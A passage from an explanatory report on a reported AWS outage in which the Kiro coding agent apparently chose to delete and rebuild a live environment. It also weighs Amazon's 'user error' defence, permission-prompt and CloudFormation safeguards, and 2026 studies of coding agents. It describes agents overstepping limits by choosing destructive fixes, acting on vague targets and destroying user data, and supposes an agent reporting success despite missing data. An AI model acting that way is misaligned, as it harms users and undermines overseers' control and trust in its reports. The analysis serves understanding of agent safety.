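- Unconfirmed: Kiro asked and the engineer approved. The engineer may have misread the command or agreed that a rebuild was sensible. The prompt may also have been uninformative. If Kiro asked to run a script called "redeploy", for example, the deletion might have been inside the script.
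- Unconfirmed: the engineer had switched the prompts off. This could have been a deliberate use of `trust-all`, against AWS's published advice, or a narrower setting from an earlier task that happened to cover the deletion.
- Unconfirmed: the engineer used another interface. Kiro may have been running in the editor, as an automated job with nobody present, or in an internal version with different defaults.
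- Unconfirmed: Kiro changed a file and another system did the deleting. Many teams describe their infrastructure in files and have software that applies each change automatically. A prompt would then have concerned an edit to a file, and in Autopilot there might have been none. This fits less well with Amazon's emphasis on the engineer's role, because such software usually has a role of its own.

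The second possibility seems somewhat more likely than the others, partly because people often turn prompts off, but the evidence for it is thin.

The answer would change what "user error" means. If the engineer read a clear prompt and approved it, the phrase fairly describes at least part of what happened. If the engineer had turned off the prompts in a production system, that would also be a user's mistake, but Amazon would have to explain why an engineer could do so there. If an internal version of Kiro did not ask for approval by default, much of the responsibility would belong to whoever configured it. Amazon could say which of these happened without revealing anything sensitive about its systems.

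### The safeguards Amazon added

Amazon says it introduced "numerous safeguards" after the interruption, but it has named very few. In its own post, it mentions only mandatory peer review for production access. The Financial Times also reported staff training.

Peer review strengthens the check by a second person, but how much depends on what Amazon means by "production access", which can be read in at least two ways. It may mean that a colleague has to approve each change to a live system, in which case someone would probably have seen a plan to delete the environment. Or it may mean that a colleague only has to approve an engineer's request to enter the system. That might catch an overly broad role, but Kiro could then act without further review once the engineer was inside. The Stack noted that Amazon hadn't specified who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

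Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, and that "AI or not", nobody should have that much access without peer review. By that standard, Amazon's new rule was overdue. It also addresses the risk fairly directly, if it applies to individual changes.

Amazon has not described the training, so it is harder to say what it strengthens. It might teach engineers to read authorisation prompts carefully, to leave them on in production, or to choose narrower roles. The first two would make the prompts more effective, and the third would help even if nobody read them. But training only makes good behaviour more likely. A role that denies deletion would prevent it even if an engineer in a hurry ignored the training.

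Amazon has not announced any change to the prompts themselves, such as a rule that engineers must leave them on in production. It also has not explicitly said that it corrected the role, though it would be very surprising if it hadn't.

### How AWS has used agents in production since

In August 2026, the team that runs the servers passing users' requests to Kiro's language models published an account of using Kiro on live incidents. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that looks for the cause of an alarm, works out who is affected and writes up the evidence for the engineer on call. The team uses the same command-line version of Kiro that customers get.

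In Somarouthu's main example, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because responses from a model were stalling halfway through. A program that watches for new tickets starts a separate Kiro session for each one. Within about 13.5 minutes, the agent had posted a diagnosis and a recommended next step. The engineer read the post, decided what to do and typed a one-sentence instruction.

The team gives the agent only read access to AWS accounts. The on-call engineer decides whether to escalate a problem or go ahead with a fix. Engineers also review the playbooks that the agent drafts after unfamiliar incidents and uses as instructions in later sessions.

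Somarouthu reports that 96.9 per cent of the agent's tool calls only read data and argues that the team can put controls on the rest. Investigating incidents is therefore mostly reading, so the team loses little by limiting the agent to a read-only role. In one case, the agent traced 96.5 per cent of a model's errors to two of the team's isolated groups of servers, then used read-only access to check its explanation. That led to the discovery of a hidden bug in another system.

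The percentage shows much less about safety. At that rate, about 31 of an agent's 1,000 calls would do something other than read, and a single call can be enough to delete an environment. The read-only credentials provide most of the protection, and they matter more because these sessions start without a user present to answer a prompt.

This is nearly the opposite of what employees described to the Financial Times. But it is one team's account on a blog that promotes Kiro, and read-only access is more practical for investigating a fault than for repairing one. The account doesn't show how other AWS teams limit agents that have to make changes.

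Some of AWS's other material describes agents with more freedom. One AWS example for customers uses an automated process to run Kiro with no user present, so that Kiro can carry out a plan for fixing an incident. The process approves Kiro's file-editing and shell tools in advance, so the role assigned to the machine Kiro runs on is one of the main limits on the damage it can do. In August 2026, AWS also launched Kiro Crew, which lets developers leave several agents working day and night, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches Kiro Crew, an autonomous agentic orchestrator for 24/7 code development* (2026). Kiro's documentation says that Kiro Crew's Autopilot setting approves every tool for a session, although rules that forbid particular actions still apply.

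AWS has since made the prompts more precise. The later version of Kiro's *Managing tool permissions* shows that by May 2026, users of the command-line version could trust one exact command instead of the whole shell tool, and had to acknowledge a warning before turning on `trust-all`. Kiro's *Permissions*, updated on 18 November 2026, describes a larger redesign. Kiro now splits joined commands and checks each part, which addresses the weakness in the editor's old list. It also offers an "Approve for me" mode, in which a model approves actions it classifies as safe, blocks those it classifies as unsafe and refers the rest to the user.

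The redesign also lets a company set rules for all its developers. The strictest relevant rule applies, so if the company requires a prompt before every shell command, an engineer's own settings cannot remove that prompt.

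## What deleting an environment does, and how far the outage reached

If Kiro did delete a live environment in December, the harm would have depended mostly on what the environment held and whether a copy existed elsewhere.

### Environments built from a file

A cloud environment consists of rented servers, databases, storage and network addresses, plus the permissions that let them work together. An engineer can create each part by hand, but many teams list them all in a template. AWS's CloudFormation service then requests each part from AWS and assembles them into a group called a stack. The first example in AWS's *How CloudFormation works* is a template for one small server with a 20-gigabyte disk, and the next adds a fixed internet address.

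Anyone with the template can rebuild the environment in the same region or another. Deleting a stack is as easy as creating it, according to AWS's *What is CloudFormation?*, and normally removes everything in it.

This makes environments easy to delete, and AWS encourages customers to do so during development. AWS's *Prototyping* recommends creating a temporary environment for each new feature and deleting it afterwards. In March 2026, AWS suggested a similar routine for AI agents on its architecture blog, in which the agent deploys a complete application, runs some quick tests and then deletes everything it deployed.

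Deleting a stack is sometimes the only sensible option. If CloudFormation fails while building a stack for the first time, it removes what it has made and leaves a stack that can't be updated. The usual advice is to delete that stack and create it again, so "delete and recreate" is an ordinary suggestion among AWS engineers. It would have been a good one if Kiro had been working on a failed test stack, but a stack already serving customers wouldn't normally be in that state.

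### Edits that replace a resource

Engineers can also delete part of an environment by accident. When they submit an edited template, CloudFormation compares it with the current one and updates only what differs. AWS's *Understand update behaviors of stack resources* describes three possible results. Some edits take effect while the resource keeps running, some interrupt it for a while, and others require a replacement, so CloudFormation builds a new resource and deletes the old one. Moving a server to a different group of data centres, for example, requires a replacement.

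Some edits that force a replacement look trivial. If an engineer changes a database's port (the numbered channel on which it accepts connections), CloudFormation replaces the whole database. Renaming a database has the same effect, and AWS warns that customers will lose the data in the old one unless they have backed it up. Engineers can generate a preview, called a change set, that lists the resources CloudFormation would replace, but they don't have to.

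Replacing a resource usually disrupts service less than deleting the whole stack. CloudFormation normally creates the new resource, points the other parts of the stack to it and then removes the old one. Customers may not notice if the resource is a web server that stores nothing. If someone deletes the whole stack and then rebuilds it, customers have no service until the rebuild is finished.

### What a rebuild does not bring back

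A database rebuilt from a template is empty until somebody restores a backup or reloads the records, because the template only specifies how to set up the database. AWS has not published how Cost Explorer stores its figures in China, but the service there shows up to 12 months of spending, so it must keep or recalculate a lot of data. If the deletion included that data, the team would have had to recover it.

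Network addresses can change too. The fixed address in AWS's example belongs to the stack, so deleting the stack releases it, and a rebuilt stack would normally receive a different one. Programs that find the service by name can reach it once engineers update the DNS entry. Connections that rely on program settings containing the old address, or on firewall rules that admit only that address, will fail until someone edits those too.

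A live service also needs passwords and keys for the systems it connects to. If the stack includes stored secrets, CloudFormation by default deletes them permanently, according to AWS's *DeletionPolicy attribute*. Engineers then have to issue new ones and update every system that used the old ones.

Systems that depend on a rebuilt service can break even when the service itself works. CloudFormation identifies some resources by name, including roles, and AWS advises customers who have accidentally deleted a role to recreate it under the same name. Other resources get a new ID each time they are created, so anything that refers to the old ID stops working. In a system that engineers have adjusted by hand for years, finding all those references could easily take longer than rebuilding the stack.

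In December the damage apparently didn't spread that far. Amazon says the event affected only Cost Explorer. AWS's cost tools in China also include Budgets, which alerts customers when their spending passes a limit, and the Cost and Usage Report, which gives more detailed records. AWS China's *Billing and Payment* shows that each has its own network endpoint. If Amazon is right, Kiro probably deleted an environment that belonged to Cost Explorer alone, and customers could still have looked at their bills on a separate page.

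### Protections against deletion

AWS lists four main ways to protect a stack and recommends combining several of them. The table also includes a fifth, the update-replace policy, because the deletion policy doesn't cover replacements.

| Protection | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Termination protection | Makes an attempt to delete the stack fail | It is off by default, and anyone with the right permission can turn it off |
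| Deletion policy | Keeps a resource, or saves a copy, when someone deletes its stack | It does not apply when an update replaces the resource |
| Update-replace policy | Keeps or copies the old resource when an update replaces it | Without one, CloudFormation deletes the old resource |
| Stack policy | Limits what an update can do to chosen resources | It does not stop someone deleting the whole stack |
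| Access policy | Refuses requests from particular users or roles | Somebody has to make it narrow enough |

Termination protection, which seems the most obvious safeguard against the action the Financial Times described, blocks only attempts to delete a stack. AWS's *Protect CloudFormation stacks from being deleted* explains that an update can still delete a smaller stack contained in a larger one.

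The default deletion policy still protects some kinds of data. CloudFormation saves a copy, called a snapshot, of most databases in AWS's relational database service before deleting them. It also can't delete a storage bucket that still has files in it. A team that accidentally deleted a whole stack might therefore still have most of its data.

Replacing a resource can be riskier because, by default, CloudFormation deletes the old one once the new one is ready. AWS's *UpdateReplacePolicy attribute* lists no exception for databases. A customer can request a snapshot, but if the resource doesn't support snapshots, CloudFormation deletes it without one.

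Even when these protections work, engineers may have a lot to do. CloudFormation no longer manages a database that survives the deletion of its stack. If somebody rebuilds the stack from the same template, CloudFormation may create a second, empty database, and engineers then have to connect the service to the old one. Restoring a snapshot also takes time, and few teams know how long unless they have practised.

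Amazon has not said which protections the Cost Explorer environment had. It hasn't said that Kiro used CloudFormation either.

### Quinn's CloudFormation claim

A month before stating as fact that Kiro had carried out a CloudFormation teardown-and-replace, Quinn was more cautious in a column for The Register, a technology news site. Quinn pieced the story together from Reddit posts, comments on the incident and Amazon's blog post, and introduced it with "it seems". In that account, Kiro started the teardown while its user was in a production environment by mistake. LowEndBox's *The New Reality* reproduces the passage.

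Amazon's post doesn't mention CloudFormation. Neither does the original Financial Times article, Rosner-Uddin's *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026), so the detail must have come from the online comments or from Quinn's knowledge of how AWS engineers work. Some commenters may have been AWS employees with good information, but Quinn doesn't identify any. By March, Quinn had dropped the "it seems" without citing new evidence. The claim is best treated as an informed guess.

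It is also unclear which operation Quinn meant. "Teardown" suggests that Kiro deleted a whole stack and then built another. But Quinn added in February that CloudFormation often does this sort of thing, which better fits replacements during an update.

The difference affects how to judge Kiro, because an agent that deletes a stack has chosen to do so, while one that edits a template may not have recognised that the edit would replace a database. Human engineers make that mistake too. The Financial Times's sources said that Kiro had "determined" that deleting and recreating the environment was best, which fits a deliberate teardown better. Kiro could also have torn down the environment without CloudFormation, such as by deleting the resources one at a time.

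### How minutes of deletion can become hours of recovery

The timeline below is invented. It concerns a cost-reporting service whose database held 4,000 gigabytes. There is no usable snapshot, so engineers have to reload the data from the original usage records at 400 gigabytes an hour. The figures add up to 13 hours by design and are not evidence about what happened in December.

| Time since the command | Invented event |
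|---|---|
| 0:00 | An agent asks CloudFormation to delete the live stack |
| 0:12 | The deletion finishes, and customers see an error page |
| 0:15 | The agent starts to rebuild the stack from its template |
| 0:40 | The new stack is running, but its database is empty |
| 1:30 | An engineer notices that customers' charts are blank |
| 2:30 | The team gives up looking for a snapshot and starts to reload the data |
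| 12:30 | The reload finishes |
| 13:00 | Engineers finish checking the totals and reopen the service |

The deletion and rebuild take 40 minutes in total, and the reload takes ten hours. The agent might well report success at 0:40, because every resource in the template exists again. If the team had found a snapshot at 2:30 that it could restore in an hour, the service would have been back after four hours instead of 13.

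Slow detection could also produce a 13-hour interruption, even with no data to reload. This would happen if nobody checked the service for the first 11 hours and the repair then took two.

An earlier AWS outage, though not caused by a deletion, shows that a bad change can take much longer to undo than to make. In April 2011, a network configuration change caused problems that took several days to fix and disrupted Foursquare and Reddit, according to Scientific American's *Amazon.com explains recent outage that took down Foursquare and Reddit*.

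### Thirteen hours or a "brief" event

A complete loss of service for 13 hours is hard to call brief, and is nearly as long as the October outage. If Cost Explorer was unavailable in China for 13 hours, it was available for about 98.3 per cent of December, which is low for a commercial cloud service.

The two descriptions would be easier to reconcile if the interruption was partial. Perhaps customers could soon open Cost Explorer again but had to wait for some older months to reappear. Or the 13 hours might have ended when engineers closed the internal ticket, some time after most customers had the service back. Rosner-Uddin doesn't specify what the sources counted as the start and end. Thirteen hours is still the better figure, but it may overstate how long a typical customer was without the service.

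Amazon probably also meant that the event was minor, which is a fairer description. For most companies, losing a spending chart for 13 hours would matter far less than losing servers for 15 minutes.

### One region or a whole partition

Amazon said the outage affected "one of our 39 Geographic Regions," while Quinn said it affected "an entire partition." Both can be true, because Cost Explorer doesn't seem to run separately in each Chinese region.

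The endpoints for both the Beijing and Ningxia regions still seem to be in Ningxia, where AWS China's *Amazon Cost Management is now available in Amazon Web Services China* (2020) placed them. AWS China's *Amazon Services by Region*, updated on 28 February 2026, lists CloudFormation in both regions but Cost Explorer only in Ningxia. The current billing documentation gives a single address for Cost Explorer's API, which contains the code for Ningxia.

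So the affected region was probably Ningxia, and customers in Beijing probably lost the service too. This is an inference, since even Amazon's fuller statement to The Decoder doesn't name the region. Some hidden part of the service could also run in Beijing and have failed there. But the documents from 2020 and 2026 agree, so it would be surprising if AWS had used a different arrangement in December 2025.

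If the inference is right, Amazon was correct about where the fault was and Quinn about who lost the service. Amazon's comparison with 39 regions is still misleading, because it implies that customers in the other 38 were unaffected. "An entire partition" can make the outage sound larger than it was, since this partition has only two regions. The Financial Times, paraphrasing Amazon, placed the event in "parts of mainland China", which would be too narrow if every AWS customer there relied on Ningxia for Cost Explorer.

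None of these descriptions includes the number of people affected. Amazon could have published how many accounts tried to open Cost Explorer during the interruption, which would be a much better measure than a count of regions.

### Customer inquiries and public records

Amazon reported no customer inquiries, which is decent evidence that the harm was limited, especially if the interruption lasted 13 hours. On a weekday, an interruption that long would overlap with Chinese office hours unless it started in the early evening. So some customers probably found the service unavailable and presumably decided to try again later.

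But "we did not receive any" may not cover every customer who sought help, because Amazon doesn't run its Chinese regions itself. Beijing Sinnet Technology operates the Beijing region and provides its services, and Ningxia Western Cloud Data Technology (NWCD) does the same in Ningxia. A customer with a problem might have contacted one of them instead. Amazon didn't say whether its statement took their records into account.

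Because AWS uses local operators in China, it is also less clear who would have announced the interruption. Ordinary AWS outages get a terse entry on the company's Service Health Dashboard, according to Quinn. AWS China lists a Health Dashboard for both of its regions, and an entry there could confirm the date and duration.

Amazon, the Financial Times and Quinn don't cite a public entry for the outage. The AI Incident Database uses 15 December as an approximate date and notes that reports give only "mid-December", so its editors don't seem to have found an entry either. It's unclear whether AWS or its Chinese operators posted one. They may have notified account holders privately, which would leave no public record.

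## Whether any other tool would have caused the same outage

Amazon's main defence is that the same outage could have happened if the engineer had used a different tool or typed the commands by hand. That is very probably true, but calling Kiro's involvement a coincidence requires a stronger claim, either that the outage would have happened without Kiro or that it was just as likely to.

### Amazon's argument at its strongest

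AWS doesn't check whether a person or a program sent a request, so anyone working under the engineer's overly broad role could have deleted the environment by typing a command, running an old clean-up script or using another company's agent. A narrower role would have prevented all of these, while a better version of Kiro would have prevented only a deletion by Kiro. If the aim is to prevent a repeat, fixing the role is therefore more useful, and Amazon has good reason to concentrate on it.

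AWS's own history supports the argument. At 12:24 p.m. Pacific time on 24 December 2012, AWS lost part of the data it used to manage its load balancers, which spread incoming traffic across servers. One of the very few developers with access to that production environment had mistakenly run a maintenance process against the live data, and no AI agent was involved. AWS's *Summary of the December 24, 2012 Amazon ELB Service Event* (2012) describes a prolonged disruption for the affected load balancers, and Netflix's streaming service went down for hours. GeekWire attributed the outage to human error and flawed access controls, which is almost exactly how Amazon explains the December 2025 outage.

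LowEndBox accuses Amazon of blaming its staff to protect a product, but concedes that an engineer can destroy an entire server with an ordinary command shell and a couple of utilities.

In the 2012 case, the developer didn't realise that the process was running on live data, whereas the Financial Times reported that Kiro chose the deletion in December. A role that is too broad permits both mistakes, but running a harmless process in the wrong place is different from choosing a destructive fix. A single accident also can't show how often people make either mistake.

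### Three conditions for the outage

In the newspaper's account, at least three things had to be true for Cost Explorer to go down as it did. The table covers whether the outage would still have happened without each one, if everything else had stayed the same.

| Condition | Who reported it | Would the outage have happened without it? |
|---|---|---|
| The role allowed deletion | Amazon, in effect | Almost certainly not, because AWS would have refused the request |
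| Nobody else had to approve the change | The Financial Times, apparently from employees | Probably not, if the reviewer had seen the plan |
| Somebody or something decided to delete the environment | Four people familiar with the matter | No, though a different repair might have failed too |

Amazon's argument is strongest where it blames the engineer's broad access role. The only real doubt is whether a narrower role would have blocked every way of deleting the environment or just the most obvious command. But a broad role only allows a deletion, and something else has to trigger it. Amazon has not said how long the engineer had held the role. If it had been too broad for months, the engineer had presumably used it many times without taking a service down, and the role alone wouldn't explain why the outage came in mid-December.

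The effect of the missing approval is harder to judge, because it depends on what a colleague would have seen. Most engineers would object to a plan to delete the live Cost Explorer environment and rebuild it, or at least ask how long customers would be without it. A busy colleague might approve the same plan if the summary only mentioned "redeploying" the service. Peer review would have made the outage much less likely, but would not have ruled it out.

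The two sides' accounts matter most on the question of who decided to delete the environment. If the engineer told Kiro to delete it, Kiro only carried out a person's decision, and any other tool would have done the same. "Coincidence" would then be a fair description. If the engineer described a problem and Kiro chose deletion as the solution, Kiro's choice was part of the cause, and a different tool would have led to the same outage only if that tool or the engineer had also chosen deletion. The newspaper's sources describe something much closer to the second case, and Amazon has not contradicted them.

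Quinn guesses that the engineer was in a production environment by mistake. If so, the engineer might have asked for a rebuild that would have been sensible in a test environment. The main mistake would then be human, although a more cautious agent might have noticed that the system was live and stopped to ask.

The outage depended on other conditions too. If the engineer had read an authorisation prompt and refused it, the deletion would not have happened. Termination protection might also have prevented it. A quick way to restore the service would have shortened the outage.

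### How both explanations can be true

The reported outage required both a role with broad permissions, which Amazon calls "user error", and the decision to delete, which critics blame on the agent. Both explanations can therefore be correct.

Amazon's conclusion that the cause was "not AI" doesn't follow, because evidence that the role was necessary for the outage doesn't show that the outage would have happened without Kiro's decision. Critics can make a similar mistake if they treat proof that Kiro chose the deletion as evidence that the engineer's permissions were reasonable.

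flyingpenguin's *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage*, a post on a personal blog, rejects the explanation about the role altogether. It argues that if Amazon deliberately gave AI tools the same permissions as their operators, nobody had misconfigured anything. But Amazon may have intended agents to share their users' permissions and still have given this engineer more than it intended.

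The blog's objection exposes a gap in Amazon's argument. If Kiro had worked under its own narrow role, it would not have had the engineer's excessive permissions and could not have deleted the environment, though the engineer still could have done so by hand. The reported outage therefore also depended on the decision to let agents share their users' roles. That decision has no equivalent in manual work, and Amazon's "misconfigured role" explanation omits it.

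### "Could happen" and "equally likely"

Suppose a company has 10,000 repair tasks in which the role allows deletion and nobody reviews the change. Suppose also, using invented rates, that people pick a destructive fix in 1 task out of 1,000 and an agent does so in 5 out of 1,000.

The company has 10 outages if people do all the tasks and 50 if the agent does them all. The extra 40, or four in five of the agent's outages, are excess, meaning the company would have avoided them by giving the work to people. In general, the excess share is the agent's outage rate minus the human rate, divided by the agent's rate.

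| Agent's rate per 1,000 tasks (people's rate is 1) | Outages in 10,000 agent tasks | Difference from people | Excess share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 fewer | None |
| 1 | 10 | None | None |
| 2 | 20 | 10 more | 1 in 2 |
| 5 | 50 | 40 more | 4 in 5 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 more | 9 in 10 |

Amazon's statement that the same issue could occur through manual action is true in every row, because people sometimes make the mistake too, so we can't use it to determine which row describes Kiro. "Coincidence" describes the row with equal rates fairly well and the bottom row very poorly.

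In the row with a rate of 5, the chance that a person doing the same task would have avoided a given outage is at least four in five. It could be higher, because people and agents may make mistakes on different tasks. If the agent safely handled all 10 tasks that people would have gotten wrong, people would have avoided all 50 of the agent's outages and caused 10 others.

Amazon's safeguards can't settle the question either. Suppose the company corrects nine in ten of the overly broad roles, spread evenly across the tasks. Outages fall from 50 to 5 for the agent and from 10 to 1 for people. The roles were clearly worth fixing, but four of the agent's five remaining outages are still in excess of the number people cause.

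The number of tasks also matters. If engineers who use agents complete three times as many tasks, they will have three times as many outages even if the agent is as careful as a person on each task.

### Amazon's "no evidence" statement

When Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, it didn't specify whether it meant mistakes per task, per hour or per developer.

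A company could easily miss a large difference in how often rare mistakes happen. At the invented rates above, an agent doing 200 tasks would make one destructive fix on average, and would have a better than one-in-three chance of making none. Even with 1,000 tasks in each group, the average would be five mistakes against one, a gap small enough to be luck. Amazon would need thousands of comparable tasks, and would have to allow for engineers giving agents easier or harder work than they do themselves.

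Amazon is one of the few companies with enough engineers and records to attempt this comparison. If it has done so and found no difference, publishing the result would help its case far more than calling the tool's involvement a "coincidence". Its own staff may not all have agreed that it was one. Fortune reported in March that internal documents about a "trend of incidents" had at first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but that the reference no longer appeared by the time of the meeting they were written for.

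### What agents do in ordinary coding sessions

Two studies from 2026 give some idea of how often coding agents do things their users didn't want. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs that developers had made public, covering 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 software projects between September 2024 and April 2026. A language model searched each session for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer objected. A second pass removed poorly supported cases and left 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of them and judged 93 per cent to be genuine.

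In 38 per cent of the episodes, the agent broke an explicit instruction. The figure was 49 per cent in command-line sessions, where agents tend to do broader work such as deploying software. In 10 per cent, the agent went beyond what the developer had requested.

In about 90.5 per cent of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust, and another 8.4 per cent caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes (0.07 per cent), or roughly one for every 1,900 sessions, caused damage that was hard to reverse, and five of those affected systems outside the project. The count is approximate because the language model's severity labels matched the experts' 64 per cent of the time, the lowest rate for any label.

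These figures are somewhat reassuring about agents in general, but less so about an agent that works without supervision on a live system. Most of the sessions probably gave the agent nothing very valuable to destroy. In 91 per cent of the episodes whose resolution was visible in the logs, the developer had to push back before the agent put things right. Tang and colleagues conclude that the low rate of damage depends partly on developers watching closely, and doubt that this will last as people delegate longer tasks.

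One of the 11 episodes resembles the reported December event. A developer wanted to let an app's users log in without passwords. The app kept its user accounts in a "user pool" in Cognito, AWS's login service. The developer managed the pool with Terraform, which, like CloudFormation, builds infrastructure from written files. The agent changed those files in a way that recreated the pool, and the developer reported that this had destroyed existing user data. The developer later found that the agent's next changes would have deleted the pool again. The agent wrote that it had just tried to modify the pool a second time and needed to stop.

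So an agent can destroy live AWS infrastructure while trying to make a much smaller change. The agent in this case may not have recognised that its first edit would replace the pool. Its second attempt is harder to excuse because it came after the developer had complained about the lost data. The published quotations don't show whether the developer had reviewed the first change before it took effect.

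### What agents do with vague instructions

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, ran a controlled test closer to the work AWS engineers do. They built 69 kinds of operations task, such as deleting old code branches, restarting a service or rolling back a release. For each, they wrote 32 versions of the instruction, 2,208 in all, and kept everything else the same.

The versions differed in three ways: how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they named its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared or production system. The clearest instructions named a single object, while the vaguest used a phrase like "the old one" that could refer to several. A program then compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the wrong thing or done more than it needed to.

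The researchers tested five combinations of agent and model, using Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. The agents overstepped in 27.0 to 46.3 per cent of all runs, depending on the combination. Excluding runs in which the agent completed no action, the range was 55.8 to 67.8 per cent.

The agents did the most damage when the instruction left the target vague. The share of their actions that were safe fell from 67.9 per cent when the instruction identified the target exactly to 8.6 per cent when it was vaguest. Given a vague instruction, the agents usually picked a plausible target and went ahead.

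Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could have spread and been impossible to undo (64.0 per cent of runs) as when it would have been contained (65.5 per cent). If an engineer was in the wrong environment, an agent that behaved like the ones in the test would have been a poor safeguard, because signs that the system was live would hardly have made it less likely to act. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 case at a company called PocketOS, where an agent working on a pre-release environment reportedly deleted the production database and its backups.

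The test also found large differences between tools. OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 asked the user a clarifying question in 1.7 per cent of runs, whereas Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 did so in 44.5 per cent. One model asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, so the program around the model matters too. If agents differ this much from each other, an agent could easily differ from a person.

The researchers deliberately made the conditions harsh. They switched off all confirmations, made most of the instructions vague and used simulated versions of the larger services. Two of the three models were small, and a stronger model might have done better. Ji and colleagues describe the results as a stress test, not a forecast of how often companies will have incidents. Confirmations might help less than one would hope. The researchers cite a report from Anthropic that Claude Code users approve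 93 per cent of its permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, but people who nearly always approve may stop reading the prompts.

### The missing human comparison

Neither group of researchers gave the same tasks to human engineers, so their results can't be used to calculate the ratio in the invented example. An overstep rate of 30 per cent would look terrible if experienced engineers overstepped in 2 per cent of the same tasks, but ordinary if they did so in 25 per cent. An engineer told to delete "the old one" would usually ask which one, so the human rate is probably lower, at least for the vaguest instructions, though this is a guess.

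Kiro isn't among the agents named in either study. Tang and colleagues also note that their data underrepresent private projects and use inside organisations, which is where the December event took place. Even an accurate error rate for Kiro would give only the odds of an error, not what the engineer asked for in December or whether Kiro suggested the deletion. The studies make the newspaper's sources more believable by showing that agents do this kind of thing, but they can't confirm the account.

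### The commentators' arguments

Quinn accuses Amazon of protecting its AI tools at the expense of its engineers, but doesn't think such tools are uniquely dangerous and admits to not having used Kiro at scale. Quinn argues that a healthy engineering organisation would accept that its tool had contributed to an incident and explain what it was changing. Quinn adds that peer review needs people, and that Amazon has been laying off thousands of them.

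In Amazon's defence, it did announce changes, and it blamed a role in its post without naming any person. Customers who run Kiro have a legitimate interest in knowing whether the product was at fault. Amazon's explanation could be correct even if it is self-interested. Quinn paraphrases Amazon as saying that the AI did exactly what it was told, but Amazon hasn't said that, and it would be a much better defence than the one Amazon gave.

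Middleton's view is that nobody, "AI or not", should have had so much access without peer review. On the cause of the outage, this is closer to Amazon's position than to Quinn's. But it also suggests that the error may have been Amazon's rather than an engineer's, because engineers don't usually decide how much access their company gives them. The best objection to Middleton's view is that waiting for a reviewer can prolong an outage when a service is already failing, but nobody has said that Kiro was responding to an emergency.

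James Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told TechTarget that some clients were struggling with "lazy engineering", with developers under pressure to deliver faster giving AI too much latitude. He wasn't describing AWS specifically, but an AI tool could also have mattered there in this way. If the engineers went without the usual second approval because an agent was doing the work, using Kiro contributed to the missing approval as well as to the decision to delete.

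There is no direct evidence that using an agent changed how the engineers behaved. Engineers in a hurry also skip checks when they use ordinary scripts, and Andersen partly excuses the problem as the learning process that comes with any new technology. Still, Amazon's argument assumes that everything else would have stayed the same with a different tool, and people may behave differently when an agent is doing the job.

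Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester Research, argued more broadly that "AI guardrails are suggestions rather than hard boundaries". That fairly describes a written instruction asking a model to be careful, but not an access role, whose limits AWS enforces whatever the model decides. Amazon could reply that it had a hard boundary in December but had put it in the wrong place. Cornwall recommended more testing, both traditional and AI-based, but this would have done little here, because tests are meant to catch faulty code and the reported failure was a decision to delete a live environment.

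Cornwall also predicted more outages in which "the AI broke it", because the volume of AI-generated code may overwhelm the people who test it. Outages could increase even if agents made fewer mistakes per task than people do.

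## The disputed second incident and the March 2026 retail outages

Amazon employees told the Financial Times that an AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, had also been involved in an outage before the one in December. In March 2026, a run of failures on Amazon's shopping site led to more reports about AI tools. Amazon disputes parts of both accounts.

### What Amazon said about the second incident

According to the employees' account, as summarised in Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*, the "second" incident happened before the December 2025 outage.

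In its first answer, Amazon accepted that there had been two incidents, since it blamed user error "in both instances", according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*. To name a cause, Amazon must have known which event the reporters meant. The Decoder quoted Amazon as saying that no "customer facing AWS service" was affected, which many readers would have taken to mean that an internal service was.

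Amazon then called the claim of a second event at AWS "entirely false" in its blog post, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

All of these statements can be true if a team that works on the shopping site used Q Developer and broke one of its own systems. There would then have been a second incident involving an AI tool, as the employees said, but it would not have affected any AWS service, customer-facing or not. The newspaper would have correctly reported the incident but attributed it to the wrong division, an easy mistake because Q Developer is an AWS product. The senior AWS employee who said "we" had seen at least two production outages may have meant Amazon as a whole.

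Amazon's first answer is still odd on this reading, because the obvious reply to reporters writing about AWS was that the second event had happened outside AWS. Perhaps the press office did not yet know that. Or perhaps the event affected an internal AWS system, and Amazon was counting only harm to customers when it denied any impact on AWS. Amazon and the employee may also have meant different events, since the employee said "at least two".

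Amazon is probably right about the location. It has the records, and a spokesperson made a specific claim that many employees would recognize if it were false. But the Financial Times has not conceded the point. The phrase "entirely false" led some readers to think there had been no second incident, which Amazon has never said.

The employees said the second incident happened before mid-December 2025 but gave no date. Neither side has named the system or said how long the disruption lasted or who noticed it. Amazon has not said what the user's error was.

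It is also unclear what Q Developer did. If it ran a destructive command, the incident would be very similar to the reported deletion in December, and Amazon's description of AI involvement as a coincidence would be harder to accept. The two incidents would have little in common if it gave an engineer bad advice. The senior employee's phrase "without intervention" is weak evidence that Q Developer acted rather than advised.

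### The outages of 2 and 5 March

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March, according to a Financial Times account cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Details have emerged about two of them, mostly from internal documents reported by Business Insider. NDTV repeats the main figures, as does Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*.

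| | 2 March | 5 March |
|---|---|---|
| What shoppers saw | Wrong delivery times at checkout | Failed checkouts, changing prices, app crashes, missing order histories |
| Reported lost orders | 120,000 | 6.3 million |
| Cause in the internal documents | Amazon's AI assistant Q, in part | A production change made without the formal documentation and approval process |
| Reported link to AI | Yes | None |

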